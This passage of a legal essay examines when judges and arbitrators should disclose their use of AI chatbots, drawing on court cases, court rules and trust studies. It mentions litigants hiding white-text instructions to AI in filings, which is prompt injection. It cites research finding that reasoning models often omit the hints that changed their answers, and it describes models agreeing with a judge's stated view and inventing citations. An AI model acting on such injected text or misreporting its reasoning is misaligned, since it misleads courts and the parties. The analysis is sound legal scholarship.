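Smith's case was about software that scored teachers. Courts began considering secret software before judges had chatbots, and the best-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that compares a person with similar people to estimate how likely he is to reoffend. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge mentioned this when he refused probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

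The company behind COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it, and he relied on *Gardner*, which Wisconsin courts already applied to ordinary sentences. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the court, called the comparison "imperfect" because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the report. It listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including that he had been arrested 12 times. He could have corrected any wrong answers or argued that other facts made the score misleading.

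The court let judges keep using COMPAS, but the score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. Reports must also warn judges that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet tested the program on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it overrates the risk from minority offenders, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. According to the Colombian ruling discussed below, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

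*Loomis* has drawn much criticism, including in the law review article *Algorithmic Injustice*. Checking the answers doesn't help much if the formula is faulty. Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but he could not find out whether the program gave them too much weight. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" also doesn't know how much to discount the score.

The decision still gives little support to private AI advice, because it relied on both Loomis and the judge being able to read the output. A chatbot's workings are at least as hard to inspect as the COMPAS formula, but a party who has the judge's question and the chatbot's answer can ask the question again with one fact changed, such as the blocked drain. Loomis could not run this kind of test on COMPAS.

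Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores grew compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, did the calculations and kept its method secret even from the district. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued.

The district admitted that it never checked the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would. Smith noted that a typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that the district would not promptly correct an error even after someone found it. Under earlier rulings in that part of the country, a public school had to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Smith ruled in May 2017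 that the teachers' procedural claim could go to trial.

Amrein-Beardsley describes this as a significant departure from earlier federal rulings, which had upheld the use of such scores to dismiss teachers. Her abstract slightly overstates the ruling by saying the court found that Houston violated the teachers' rights. Smith decided only that their evidence was strong enough for a trial. According to the blog post *Houston Court Throws Out VAM* (Curmudgucation, 2017), Smith considered overturning the policy the proper remedy. Education Week (2017) reported that the case settled that October, before going to trial. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

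In a footnote, Smith described the score in *Loomis* as a "non-determinative factor". The teachers' scores, by contrast, had led directly to dismissals. Loomis could also check his own arrest record, while no teacher could check the test results of every pupil in the comparison. The cases suggest that people need more information when a decision depends more on software. Smith's requirement of enough detail to show an error is a useful minimum for AI advice too, and telling the homeowner only that the judge "used AI" would not have met it.

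### Two Colombian cases about chatbots

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court dealt with a judge who had consulted ChatGPT 3.5. A mother wanted her autistic son's health insurer to waive his charges and pay for his transport to therapy. In January 2023 an appeal judge upheld a ruling in her favour and included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in his decision.

The constitutional court found no violation of due process because the judge had consulted ChatGPT only after deciding the case. It inferred this from the order of the written decision, in which he set out the law, applied it to the boy and only then turned to ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because judges seldom write their reasons in the order they thought of them, and a judge who had asked ChatGPT first could have produced the same document.

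The court's general guidance may matter more than the result. Judges who use AI must explain what they used it for, to what extent, and where its output appears in the case. A judge who hides this use fails in his legal duties and puts the parties' right of contradiction at risk. The court would let judges use AI to correct and summarise texts, but not to interpret facts or evidence or decide the case. It also held that the judge in this case had not been fully transparent, even though he had printed the whole exchange. In the court's view, judges must understand a tool well enough to explain it, so copying out its answers isn't enough.

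A court later applied this guidance to an undisclosed use of AI. Osbert Orozco Pérez was on trial in Cali for sexual offences against a child. In September 2025, while preparing closing arguments, his lawyer found a draft judgment that a court employee had uploaded to the electronic case file by mistake. The draft, which bore the judge's signature, convicted Orozco and sentenced him to 18 years. In it, the victim's testimony was followed by an analysis that began with thanks to the user for sharing the testimony and a promise to assess how useful it would be for a conviction. The analysis ended with an offer to draft part of the judgment.

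In *STP21973-2025* (2025), the Sala de Decisión de Tutelas N.º 2, a panel of Colombia's Supreme Court, ordered another judge to take over the case because the draft showed that the trial court had made up its mind before hearing closing arguments. A draft written entirely by a person would therefore have led to the same result. Separately, the panel concluded that the AI analysis was a legal assessment aimed at conviction, not a "neutral synthesis" of the evidence, and that Colombia's rules forbid AI to take over the weighing of evidence. Orozco's lawyer learned of the draft and the AI analysis only through a clerical error.

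### Whether parties may see a judge's thinking

A judge could accept everything in *Gardner* and still object that a conversation with a chatbot is part of his thinking. Parties are entitled to the evidence and to his reasons, but not to his notes, first drafts or private doubts, and they may not question him about how he reached his decision. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to a cabinet member in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), comparing him to a judge and disapproving of questions about how he had made a decision. Having to disclose their working might also make judges think less freely.

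The objection is partly right, but it doesn't distinguish between a judge reflecting in private on material the parties have already seen and a judge acquiring new material in private. The complaint in Gardner was that the judge had considered confidential pages, not that he had deliberated alone. The answer about clay was also new material, because it gave the judge a fact that was neither in the record nor in any published law. His decision to believe it was reflection, which he could have kept to himself.

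A practical test is whether the output gave the judge a fact, an argument or an opinion that the parties had no chance to answer. It doesn't matter whether he thinks it influenced him, for the reason Lord Denning gave.

An AI summary of the record is harder to classify as either new material or reflection. In principle it contains only what the parties have already seen, so it looks like reflection. If the model makes something up, as in the transcript summary that included a witness who never testified, the invention is new material. But the more likely fault is an omission, such as the 45-minute wait left out of the summary of kerbside voting. An omission adds no new material, and a judge's own notes, which nobody asks to see, also leave things out.

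A judge who takes notes has heard the testimony, but a judge who is given an AI summary of the transcript may not have read it. If he uses the summary to navigate the transcript and then reads the important pages, the summary is an aid to reflection and he can keep it private. If he reads the summary instead of the transcript, he is deciding on a different record from the one the parties argued about. The parties should then see the summary, because they are most likely to notice what is missing.

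Whether the parties need to see an AI draft depends largely on what the judge gave the model. If he has decided the case and supplies his own reasons, the draft is close to dictation, and the parties will read those reasons in the judgment anyway. If he supplies only the outcome and asks for reasons, the model may produce an argument that neither side made, and the losing party will first see it in the judgment. The French rule sensibly addresses this problem for points of law by requiring the judge to put the new argument to the parties before deciding.

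American judges often ask the winning side's lawyers to draft the decision. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but it upheld the findings there, partly because the other side had had a chance to respond to the draft. The argument for showing the losing side an AI draft is weaker, because a winning lawyer is openly partisan and an AI model is not supposed to be. It becomes stronger if the judge has asked the model for reasons to support one result, because the model will then write much as the winner's lawyer would.

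The analysis in Orozco's file shows why opinions have to count as new material. It dealt only with testimony his lawyer had heard, so under a rule limited to new facts it would have counted as reflection on known evidence. But it also gave an opinion on whether the witness was believable, and his lawyer did not know that the adviser behind it existed. A list of the places where two witnesses disagree, with page numbers, gives the judge no such opinion. The Colombian panel made nearly the same distinction, but it treated forming the opinion as something a judge may not delegate at all, so showing it to the defence would not have made it acceptable.

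## What a disclosure would contain, and what it would cost

If the judge in the wall case accepts that the homeowner should be able to respond to what the chatbot told him, he still has to decide how much to show her, and when. A one-line notice and a complete copy of his chat would both count as disclosure, but only the copy would show her lawyer that the judge never told the chatbot about the drain.

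### Five levels of disclosure

| Level | What the homeowner would read | What her lawyer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | The court's website says its judges may use certain AI tools | Ask the judge early on what he uses them for |
| Bare notice | The judge used AI in this case | Ask for details; check the ruling for invented citations |
| Tool, version and purpose | The judge asked a named chatbot how garden walls fail | Look for a conflict of interest; send in the engineer's evidence on that subject |
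| Question and answer | The judge's exact words, and the reply that clay takes years | Point out the missing drain and rebut the claim about clay |
| Full consultation log, with a rerun | Every prompt, answer, attachment and setting, including abandoned attempts | Ask again with the drain added; test whether the judge's wording affected the answer |

The homeowner learns nothing about her own case from a general statement, though it helps if the statement names the products. A bare notice gives her a reason to worry and almost no way to check whether she should. The more precisely the judge describes the purpose, the more it helps her. Her engineer would probably think to bring up the drain if the judge wrote "how garden walls fail", but not if the judge wrote "background research".

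She gains most from seeing the question and answer, because they show what the judge left out and what he now believes. James Mixon, an attorney at the California Court of Appeal, recommends this level of disclosure whenever AI informs a judge's reasoning (Mixon, 2025, *The invisible co-judge*). Bridget McCormack, former chief justice of Michigan's Supreme Court, also wants judges to reveal their prompts when they use AI to interpret unclear terms (American Arbitration Association, *The Future of Generative AI in the Court System*).

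Disclosing the full log mainly protects against selective reporting, which a single question and answer would hide. A judge might ask about clay four times, get "it depends" three times and report only the fourth answer. He might also keep replying "Are you sure?" until the chatbot changes its answer.

A court system can automatically save every AI consultation at little cost and show the parties only the relevant part. If a dispute arises, a judge can order the rest to be disclosed.

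### Before the ruling or in it

If the homeowner reads the chatbot's answer a week before the ruling, her engineer can write two pages about the drain and the judge can change his mind. If she first reads it in the judgment, she has to pay for an appeal and wait months, and the appeal judges may never consider the engineer's two pages.

Arbel and Hoffman, whose experiments had models predict hidden contract clauses, would make the timing of disclosure depend on what the judge asks. They compare asking a model how people generally use a word to opening a dictionary. In that case, they think the judge need only disclose the tool, the question and the weight he gave the answer, so that a party can contest the method on appeal. But they write that a judge who asks a model what these two parties would have agreed to has "commissioned an expert report that no party retained or can cross-examine".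 They think that judge should tell the parties in advance which model, version, prompt and settings he means to use, or send the question to a neutral expert.

This goes further than circulating an answer for comment, because the parties see the prompt before the judge runs it. The homeowner's lawyer could add the drain to the prompt, so the judge would never read the misleading answer, which he might find hard to forget. The proposal works best for one carefully written question. Judges often use chatbots conversationally, with each answer suggesting the next question, and they could hardly give notice before each one. They could instead circulate the whole exchange before ruling. The proposal also leaves the answer off its list of things to disclose, and the parties will need it.

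The line between general and case-specific questions is less convincing. The question about clay was general in form, so the homeowner might be told of it only in the judgment, even though the answer decided her case. Rule 201 draws a better line, based on how the court uses a fact. A judge who plans to use a general answer to settle what happened to a particular wall should show the parties that answer first.

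### Why a rerun may give a different answer

A party who has the log may still be unable to reproduce what the judge read, because the company may have replaced the model. Arbel and Hoffman discuss this problem for contracts that name a model to settle future disputes, and suggest that "Model X", with no version given, should include its successors. That is sensible for a contract, but a party challenging a judge's decision could use a successor only to help check whether the answer was right, not to establish what the judge saw.

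Random variation is another cause. Some products let users reduce the randomness in a model's choice of words, but its answers can still vary. Arbel and Hoffman cite research in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs, under settings that should have produced the same answer every time.

The judge's wording also matters, and it can make a rerun misleading. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed Jonathan Choi's tests, in which GPT-4.1 answered five contested legal questions in 2,000 wordings each. They estimate that the model's verdict changed in at most 3% of wordings on two of the questions, 2–9% on a third, and roughly 30–50% on the other two.

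Suppose 2% of rewordings of a question change the AI's answer. A lawyer who privately tries 50 of them has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that favours her client (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and she could present it as proof that the answer the judge received was unreliable. So a party who reruns the question should also have to keep a log and report every attempt. One exception means little if the other 49 wordings give the same answer the judge received, but if only 25 of the 50 do, the judge should ignore the answer.

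The model may also have used material that the party can't give it. Arbel and Hoffman want lawyers who offer AI output as evidence to describe the "harness", meaning how the model was set up and what it could access, such as the web, private data or the user's earlier chats. Judges should disclose the same things. A web search may return different pages next month, and a homeowner may not be able to afford the legal database that the judge's product searches. She can still challenge an answer she can't reproduce, as long as the log contains the answer and the passages it relied on.

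### What the model's written reasoning reveals

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log may include some of it. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that a model's stated reasons and the real causes of its answer may be "entirely distinct", so this text may not explain the answer in the way we take a judge's reasons to explain a ruling.

They cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

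A model may agree with a judge because he stated his opinion, then explain its answer with three paragraphs about soil. The homeowner's lawyer would learn more from the judge's prompt than from those paragraphs. She could also use the researchers' method, deleting the judge's opinion from the prompt to see whether the answer changes.

Those models date from early 2025, and multiple-choice questions with planted hints are not much like legal work. Written reasoning is probably more useful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long calculation of damages, where a lawyer can check each line. Arbel and Hoffman respond to the wider worry by arguing that people also doubt the reasons lawyers give, and that it is better to measure how often an answer is right. That is a good reason to test models on contracts with a hidden clause that the testers know about. Such tests help less in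 the wall case, where nobody has the correct answer to compare against and the homeowner has to find the mistake herself.

### Secrecy, delay and other costs

Judges have good reasons for keeping their deliberations private, and a chat log containing a fact that the parties ought to see can also expose those deliberations. If a judge asks for reasons to rule for the insurer, the prompt shows which way he is leaning. He can avoid most of this problem by asking factual questions neutrally in a separate chat and disclosing only that chat. If a question reveals his opinion, it may also have influenced the answer, so the parties have more reason to see it. Disclosing a provisional view isn't always harmful. Some California judges publish tentative rulings before a hearing so lawyers can try to change their minds.

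Confidential material in a log, such as medical records or trade secrets, is less of a problem than it may seem, because the parties usually have it already and the court can give them the log without publishing it. A judge who thinks a document is too sensitive to show the parties' lawyers should also consider whether it was appropriate to upload it to a company's chatbot. The problem is harder when the law lets one side keep evidence from the other.

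Disclosure also takes time, and the side that benefits from delay may argue about the prompt for weeks. Arbel and Hoffman recognise that contests between models could become as expensive as contests between experts. They expect few full-scale fights, because models mostly agree in ordinary cases. That may be too optimistic, since harder cases are more likely to reach a judge. A court can limit the delay and expense by allowing each side one short written reply within a week and no questions to the judge. When a decision can't wait, such as an order needed tonight to stop a demolition, the judge can rule first and let the parties respond afterwards.

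If every ruling carries a notice about AI, lawyers will stop reading the notices. This is a strong argument against bare notices, which would soon appear on nearly everything and give lawyers nothing to act on. It is a weaker argument against disclosing specific questions and answers, because a lawyer who reads that clay takes years can see at once that this matters to her client.

Mixon fears that some lawyers will shape their arguments to suit an AI system's tendencies instead of relying on precedent. A party could also put instructions to the system in a filing, perhaps in white text that the judge wouldn't see. After a lawyer answered her questions by reading out AI output, Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, already addressed a note in one of her opinions to any AI agent reading it. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, writes on Reason that it isn't clear whether such a note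 has any effect.

The judge can avoid much of this risk by naming the model only after the parties have filed their arguments, when they can't rewrite them to suit it. An insurer with hundreds of cases before the same court could still learn which product the judges use and prepare for the next case. But secrecy would do little to stop that insurer, because it can test its filings on all the leading models anyway. With disclosure, the other side's lawyer can see the log and check whether the insurer's brief contained hidden instructions.

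A more serious worry is that judges will avoid useful tools. Courts in Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases at the end of 2024. Researchers ran a randomised trial of JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani laws and rulings and writes answers with citations, among 1,559 judges in 118 courts. Judges trained to use it resolved 1,848 more cases a year per district, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. If disclosure rules deterred judges from using such a tool, people would wait longer for a hearing. The researchers used the platform's chat logs to study what judges asked, so the gain evidently occurred with logging in place. The trial compared access to the tool with training in it, so it can't show whether judges would ask less if the parties could read their questions.

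Other judges might keep using AI and hide it. A rule that relies on judges to report their own use puts honest judges at a disadvantage, particularly if people think less of judges who admit to using AI.

### Whether disclosure reduces trust

Most experiments suggest that people think less of those who admit using AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments in which more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts and investors, judged people or firms that either disclosed using AI or did not. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure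 described the AI as only a proofreader or mentioned that a person had reviewed its work.

Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the use of AI. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) therefore suggests that disclosure may still be the better policy, and that a mandatory rule could work if organisations enforce it strictly with tools such as AI detectors. Detectors would not work well in court because they examine prose, and the judge in the wall case could have written every word of his ruling himself. Automatic logs would be a better check, at least for systems that the court controls.

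*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 94 people read a warehouse director's letter dismissing one of their imagined coworkers. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while others saw only a loading symbol. Those who knew about ChatGPT found his way of working less typical, thought him less committed and less authentic, and trusted him less. Their objections were about effort and sincerity more than accuracy. A losing party might well feel the same about a judge who left the reasoning to AI.

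Experiments about courts have mostly measured fairness instead of trust. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), 1,710 Americans read about a man who lost a claim for a camera refund, was refused bail or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The story varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether people could follow the reasoning. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, gave these results:

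| Change in the story | Change in fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.58 |
| The man has a hearing | +0.29 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.30 |

Together, then, a hearing and reasoning that people could follow added about as much as the algorithm took away. In the story, anyone could replicate that reasoning to see how changing one factor would affect the result. This is close to what a rerun offers, although it covered the whole decision rather than one piece of advice.

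People seem to mind AI much less when a judge consults it but still makes the decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people assessed decisions by a human, an algorithm or a human reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. Human review closed the gap in perceived fairness completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. It did so even when the human barely examined the recommendation. A token review may therefore make people accept a bad algorithm, a danger the researchers call "human-washing".

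This seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann, who found a loss of trust even when a person had checked the AI's work. Participants may have reacted differently because a court procedure that includes an algorithm sounds official, whereas a professor who grades with ChatGPT sounds as if he is taking a shortcut. A judge's private use of a chatbot is probably closer to the professor's. The participants were also onlookers reading short scenarios, and someone who has just lost a real case may be less forgiving.

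Lost trust would be a poor reason to hide the answer about clay. In the warehouse experiment, the people who kept their trust in the director did not know about ChatGPT. Concealment preserves that kind of trust only until someone finds out, as Orozco's lawyer did in Colombia through a clerk's mistake. Disclosing that a judge owns shares in the insurer would also reduce trust in him, but we would still expect him to disclose them. The loss of trust suggests that people care about the fact being disclosed. KOTA Radio's *Survey finds 73 percent of Californians unaware courts use AI* reports an online poll in which 91% of Californians wanted courts to have to tell the parties when AI helped prepare a ruling, though people tend to agree with a question like that when it requires nothing of them.

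But people can care about a fact and still overreact to it. They trusted someone less for using AI as a proofreader, though proofreading gives a losing party nothing to challenge. Disclosing it in every case would reduce trust in courts somewhat and catch almost no errors. That loss of trust is easier to justify when the disclosure lets someone find a mistake.

A study of news readers suggests that detail makes this more likely. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice and a detailed one. The detailed notice lowered trust and subscriptions, while the one-line notice left both about the same as no notice. Readers checked sources somewhat more with the one-line notice than with none, and most with the detailed one. A publisher might therefore prefer the single line, but a court discloses AI advice so that the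 parties will check it, so it should use the detailed notice.

### Matching the disclosure to the consultation

The six consultations need different disclosures, because they give the parties different things to check.

| Consultation | What to disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing prose | General statement naming the products | At any time |
| Finding authorities | General statement, plus any decisive authority that neither side raised | The authority before the ruling |
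| Summarising the record | General statement if the judge then reads the important passages; prompt and summary if not | The summary before the ruling |
| Asking what a word means | Question and answer; full log if the answer changes with the wording | Before the ruling |
| Asking a factual question | Question and answer, with a chance to file evidence | Before the ruling |
| Asking who should win | Full log, with a chance to rerun it | Before the ruling, if the law allows the request at all |

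These are minimums. If a party to a case made the model that the judge used, the judge should name the model, whatever he asked it, unless he used it only to polish his prose.

When a judge finds a new authority through an AI chat, the parties need to see the authority more than the chat, because they can read it and argue about it without knowing the judge's search terms.

In the clay example, disclosing the judge's question and the chatbot's answer would usually be enough, because the homeowner's engineer can rebut the claim without running any software. The full log would matter if she suspected that the judge had tried several wordings. Disclosure doesn't make the research proper, though, and asking the parties first would have taken no longer than sending them the chatbot's answer.

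When a judge asks a model who should win a case, the fullest disclosure is needed, because a mistake in the answer could come from the documents he uploaded, the order in which he described the two sides, or a fact the model made up. Where the law allows judges to ask this, the judge should write down his provisional view first. The parties could then see whether the answer changed his mind, and respond to whatever changed it.

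## Present rules for judges and arbitrators, and what followed when hidden use was found

Few of the rules courts have written so far would require the judge in the wall case to show the homeowner anything. Under most of them, judges are expected to check an AI model's output and make the decision themselves, but can choose whether to disclose. Colombia's guidance is unusually strict because it requires judges to explain their use of AI.

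### American rules

The federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since 31 July 2025. They never published it, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The guidance cautions judges and their staff against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that they independently verify all AI output. It also recommends that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, to whom, and whether their practice is consistent with such things as confidentiality and "protecting the integrity of the Judiciary". A judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has still followed this recommendation.

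No permanent version had replaced the guidance by September 2026. Sidney Thomas, the appeal judge who leads the judiciary's AI task force, said that month that the group had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, and InternetUA reports that more may follow within a year. In March 2026, committees of the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) were still discussing whether to switch on generative AI features in the courts' legal research subscriptions. Yet more than a third of the judges who answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues had already reported using Westlaw's AI research tools. Either many judges had access some other way, or the committees and the judges meant different features.

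Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who tested Merlin, describes the result in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*: "We're all operating on an ad hoc basis". The homeowner may therefore be told about the chatbot in one district but not in another.

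Some states have gone further, including New York, whose interim policy of 10 October 2025 applies to every judge and employee of the state courts and lists permitted and prohibited uses of AI (Ballard, *A Code of Artificial Conduct*). The committee behind the policy, the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026), has since added ethical recommendations for judges and their staff.

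California's guidance on disclosing AI use is stricter for a courthouse leaflet than for a ruling. A model policy from the state's Artificial Intelligence Task Force (2025) requires a label or watermark on any written or visual work for the public if AI generated a substantial part of it, but the policy covers judges only outside their adjudicative work. Under a separate standard for rulings, which the task force recommended in June 2025, judges are asked only to consider disclosure.

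### Rules in England, Canada, Brazil and the European Union

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) states that "Judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. It also says that AI is a poor way to find new information that the user can't verify, and that judges must read the underlying documents themselves. So it advises against asking AI the question about clay, but doesn't clearly require a judge who asks it anyway to tell anyone.

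A judge may also have to tell the parties because of Lord Denning's rule about hidden material, which is part of the general law on fair hearings and cannot be repealed by guidance for judges. The sentence about preparatory work is easiest to defend if it covers reading, searching and note-taking, but not a new fact that decides the case. The word "generally" allows that reading, but a busy judge could easily miss it.

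Under the same guidance, if a litigant without a lawyer seems to have used a chatbot to prepare her case, the judge may ask her about it and about what she did to check the answers. The guidance does not say that she may ask the judge the same questions.

Canada's Federal Court promised in December 2023 not to use AI in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. This is stronger than anything in the American guidance, but it concerns how the court as an institution will adopt AI. It is less clear that a judge asking an AI a background question about clay counts as using AI in making a judgment.

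A 2025 resolution in Brazil allows judges not to disclose their use of AI but requires courts to log it. The logs could work well because an auditor would not have to rely on anyone's memory. But the parties may never learn that they can ask for a log, and many courts have been slow to set one up.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving people a right to know when AI has advised a decision maker. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The class also includes similar systems for arbitration and other private dispute resolution, but tools for narrow tasks such as tidying prose can fall outside it. High-risk systems must record their activity automatically. Anyone who uses one to help make decisions about people must tell them so, and a person significantly affected by a decision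 may ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. They may still not cover the wall case, because a system's classification depends mainly on the use its maker intended, and the makers of general chatbots don't sell them as tools for judging. An explanation of the system's role also needn't include the judge's question or the chatbot's answer, so the homeowner might learn only that a chatbot had "supported background research".

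### Guidance for arbitrators

In March 2025 guidance, the American Arbitration Association tells arbitrators to disclose their use of generative AI when it materially affects the process or the reasoning behind the decision. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, encourages arbitrators in its 2025 guideline to consult the parties about using AI. The timing is better because the parties can object before the arbitrator uses AI. The American test relies on arbitrators to judge what influenced them, which people do badly.

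Parties to an arbitration can also write their own rule, whereas the homeowner cannot negotiate one with a judge. At the start of the case, the parties could agree that the arbitrator may use AI to organise documents but must show them any question put to the AI about the disputed facts, along with its answer. Such an agreement has some force because in many countries a court can annul an award if the arbitrator departed from the agreed procedure.

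| Rule | Whom it covers | What it allows | What the parties must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal interim guidance, 2025 | Judges and court staff | Use and experiment, without delegating decisions | Nothing fixed; users consider whether and whom to tell |
| California's standard for adjudication, 2025 | Judges | AI in adjudicative tasks, with checks | Nothing fixed; judges consider disclosure |
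| England and Wales, 2025 | Judges, tribunal members and staff | Summaries and administration; advises against legal analysis | Generally nothing |
| Canada's Federal Court, 2023 | The court | No AI in making judgments without public consultation | The public hears of such plans first |
| Brazil's resolution, 2025 | Judges and court staff | Help with drafting, under the judge's review | Nothing, unless the judge chooses; the court logs the use |
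| EU AI Act | Makers and users of AI intended for judicial work | Use as a high-risk system | That the system helped and, on request, its role, once the duties apply |
| American Arbitration Association, 2025 | Its arbitrators | AI as an aid, without delegating decisions | Any use that materially affects the process or reasoning |
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, 2025 | Arbitrators who follow it | AI as an aid, without delegating decisions | The arbitrator's plans, if the arbitrator consults them as encouraged |

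None of these rules would clearly have given the homeowner the judge's question and the chatbot's answer before the ruling.

### Two judges explain themselves to the Senate

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit accusing the directors and officers of CorMedix, a drug company, of misleading investors. Three weeks later a defence lawyer wrote to him about errors in his opinion. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later listed them in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed to the defendants statements they said they had never made, quoted passages that were not in the decisions it cited, and misreported how other cases had ended.

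Neals withdrew the opinion. In October, Neals (2025) explained that a law student working for him had researched the case with ChatGPT, against his chambers' rules and without telling anyone, and that his chambers had then issued an early draft by mistake. He had told his staff about his ban on generative AI only verbally, and has since put it in writing.

According to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, the defence lawyer's letter had not mentioned AI, and the court again refused to dismiss the case in its corrected opinion, issued in late August. In a footnote to that opinion, the court said it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", which was true but did not disclose that ChatGPT was involved.

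The second case began on 20 July 2025, when Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. The order also quoted four phrases that were not in the law and cited declarations from four people who appeared nowhere in the record. The state pointed out the errors two days later, and the court replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date. When the state asked the court to restore the first version to the docket, the public list of filings in the case, it refused, calling the mistakes "clerical".

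Wingate (2025) told the Senate committee, through the courts' administrators, that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order and that his chambers had issued the draft before anyone reviewed it. He removed the order because he feared that people, including litigants without lawyers, might cite it, and said the docket recorded the replacement. A second clerk in his chambers now reviews every draft, and staff print every case it cites from Westlaw and attach the printouts.

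Those are good checks for invented cases. But the corrected order still cited one, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which the news site Mississippi Today had questioned in July. Wingate didn't mention it in his letter three months later.

### *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that blocked the law while the case continued. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated that injunction and sent the case to a different judge. In the court's opinion, Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The court imposed no sanction on Wingate. The third judge on the panel, Catharina Haynes, joined only the paragraph that vacated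 the injunction and reassigned the case, so the criticism comes from two judges.

Smith wrote that the panel was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have seen the original order. It had seen the order only because the state attached a copy to a later motion. The clerk's office had also kept a copy under its retention rules, but the public could not see it on the docket. Without the state's copy, the appeal judges might have had to compare the corrected order with the parties' memories of the faulty one.

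The panel also had to rely on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose. The opinion includes a sarcastic accusation that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", ignored and manipulated the law. But it was hard to tell whether Perplexity had only arranged material from the docket, in which case the legal reasoning was Wingate's, or had supplied some of the reasoning, which nobody on his staff may have weighed. A saved copy of the clerk's prompts and Perplexity's answers could have shown which.

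The teachers, students and others who had won the injunction lost it, so the state can enforce the law again while the case continues. They hadn't used Perplexity or written the order. They might have lost the injunction anyway, because the panel also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. But when a judge's use of AI makes a ruling defective, the side that won usually bears the burden of correcting it.

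### An arbitration award with no real authorities

The fullest judicial discussion of hidden AI use by a decision maker concerns an arbitrator. In the Quebec Superior Court case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a care provider called Osman had claimed about $1.2 million from a public health body for beds Osman had kept available. Its contract required written notice of any dispute within 90 days. Osman's association gave notice nearly three years after the health body refused to pay, and the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

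The court found that the one article and four decisions Jeanniot had cited in support of his own reasoning did not exist. His other references appeared only in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

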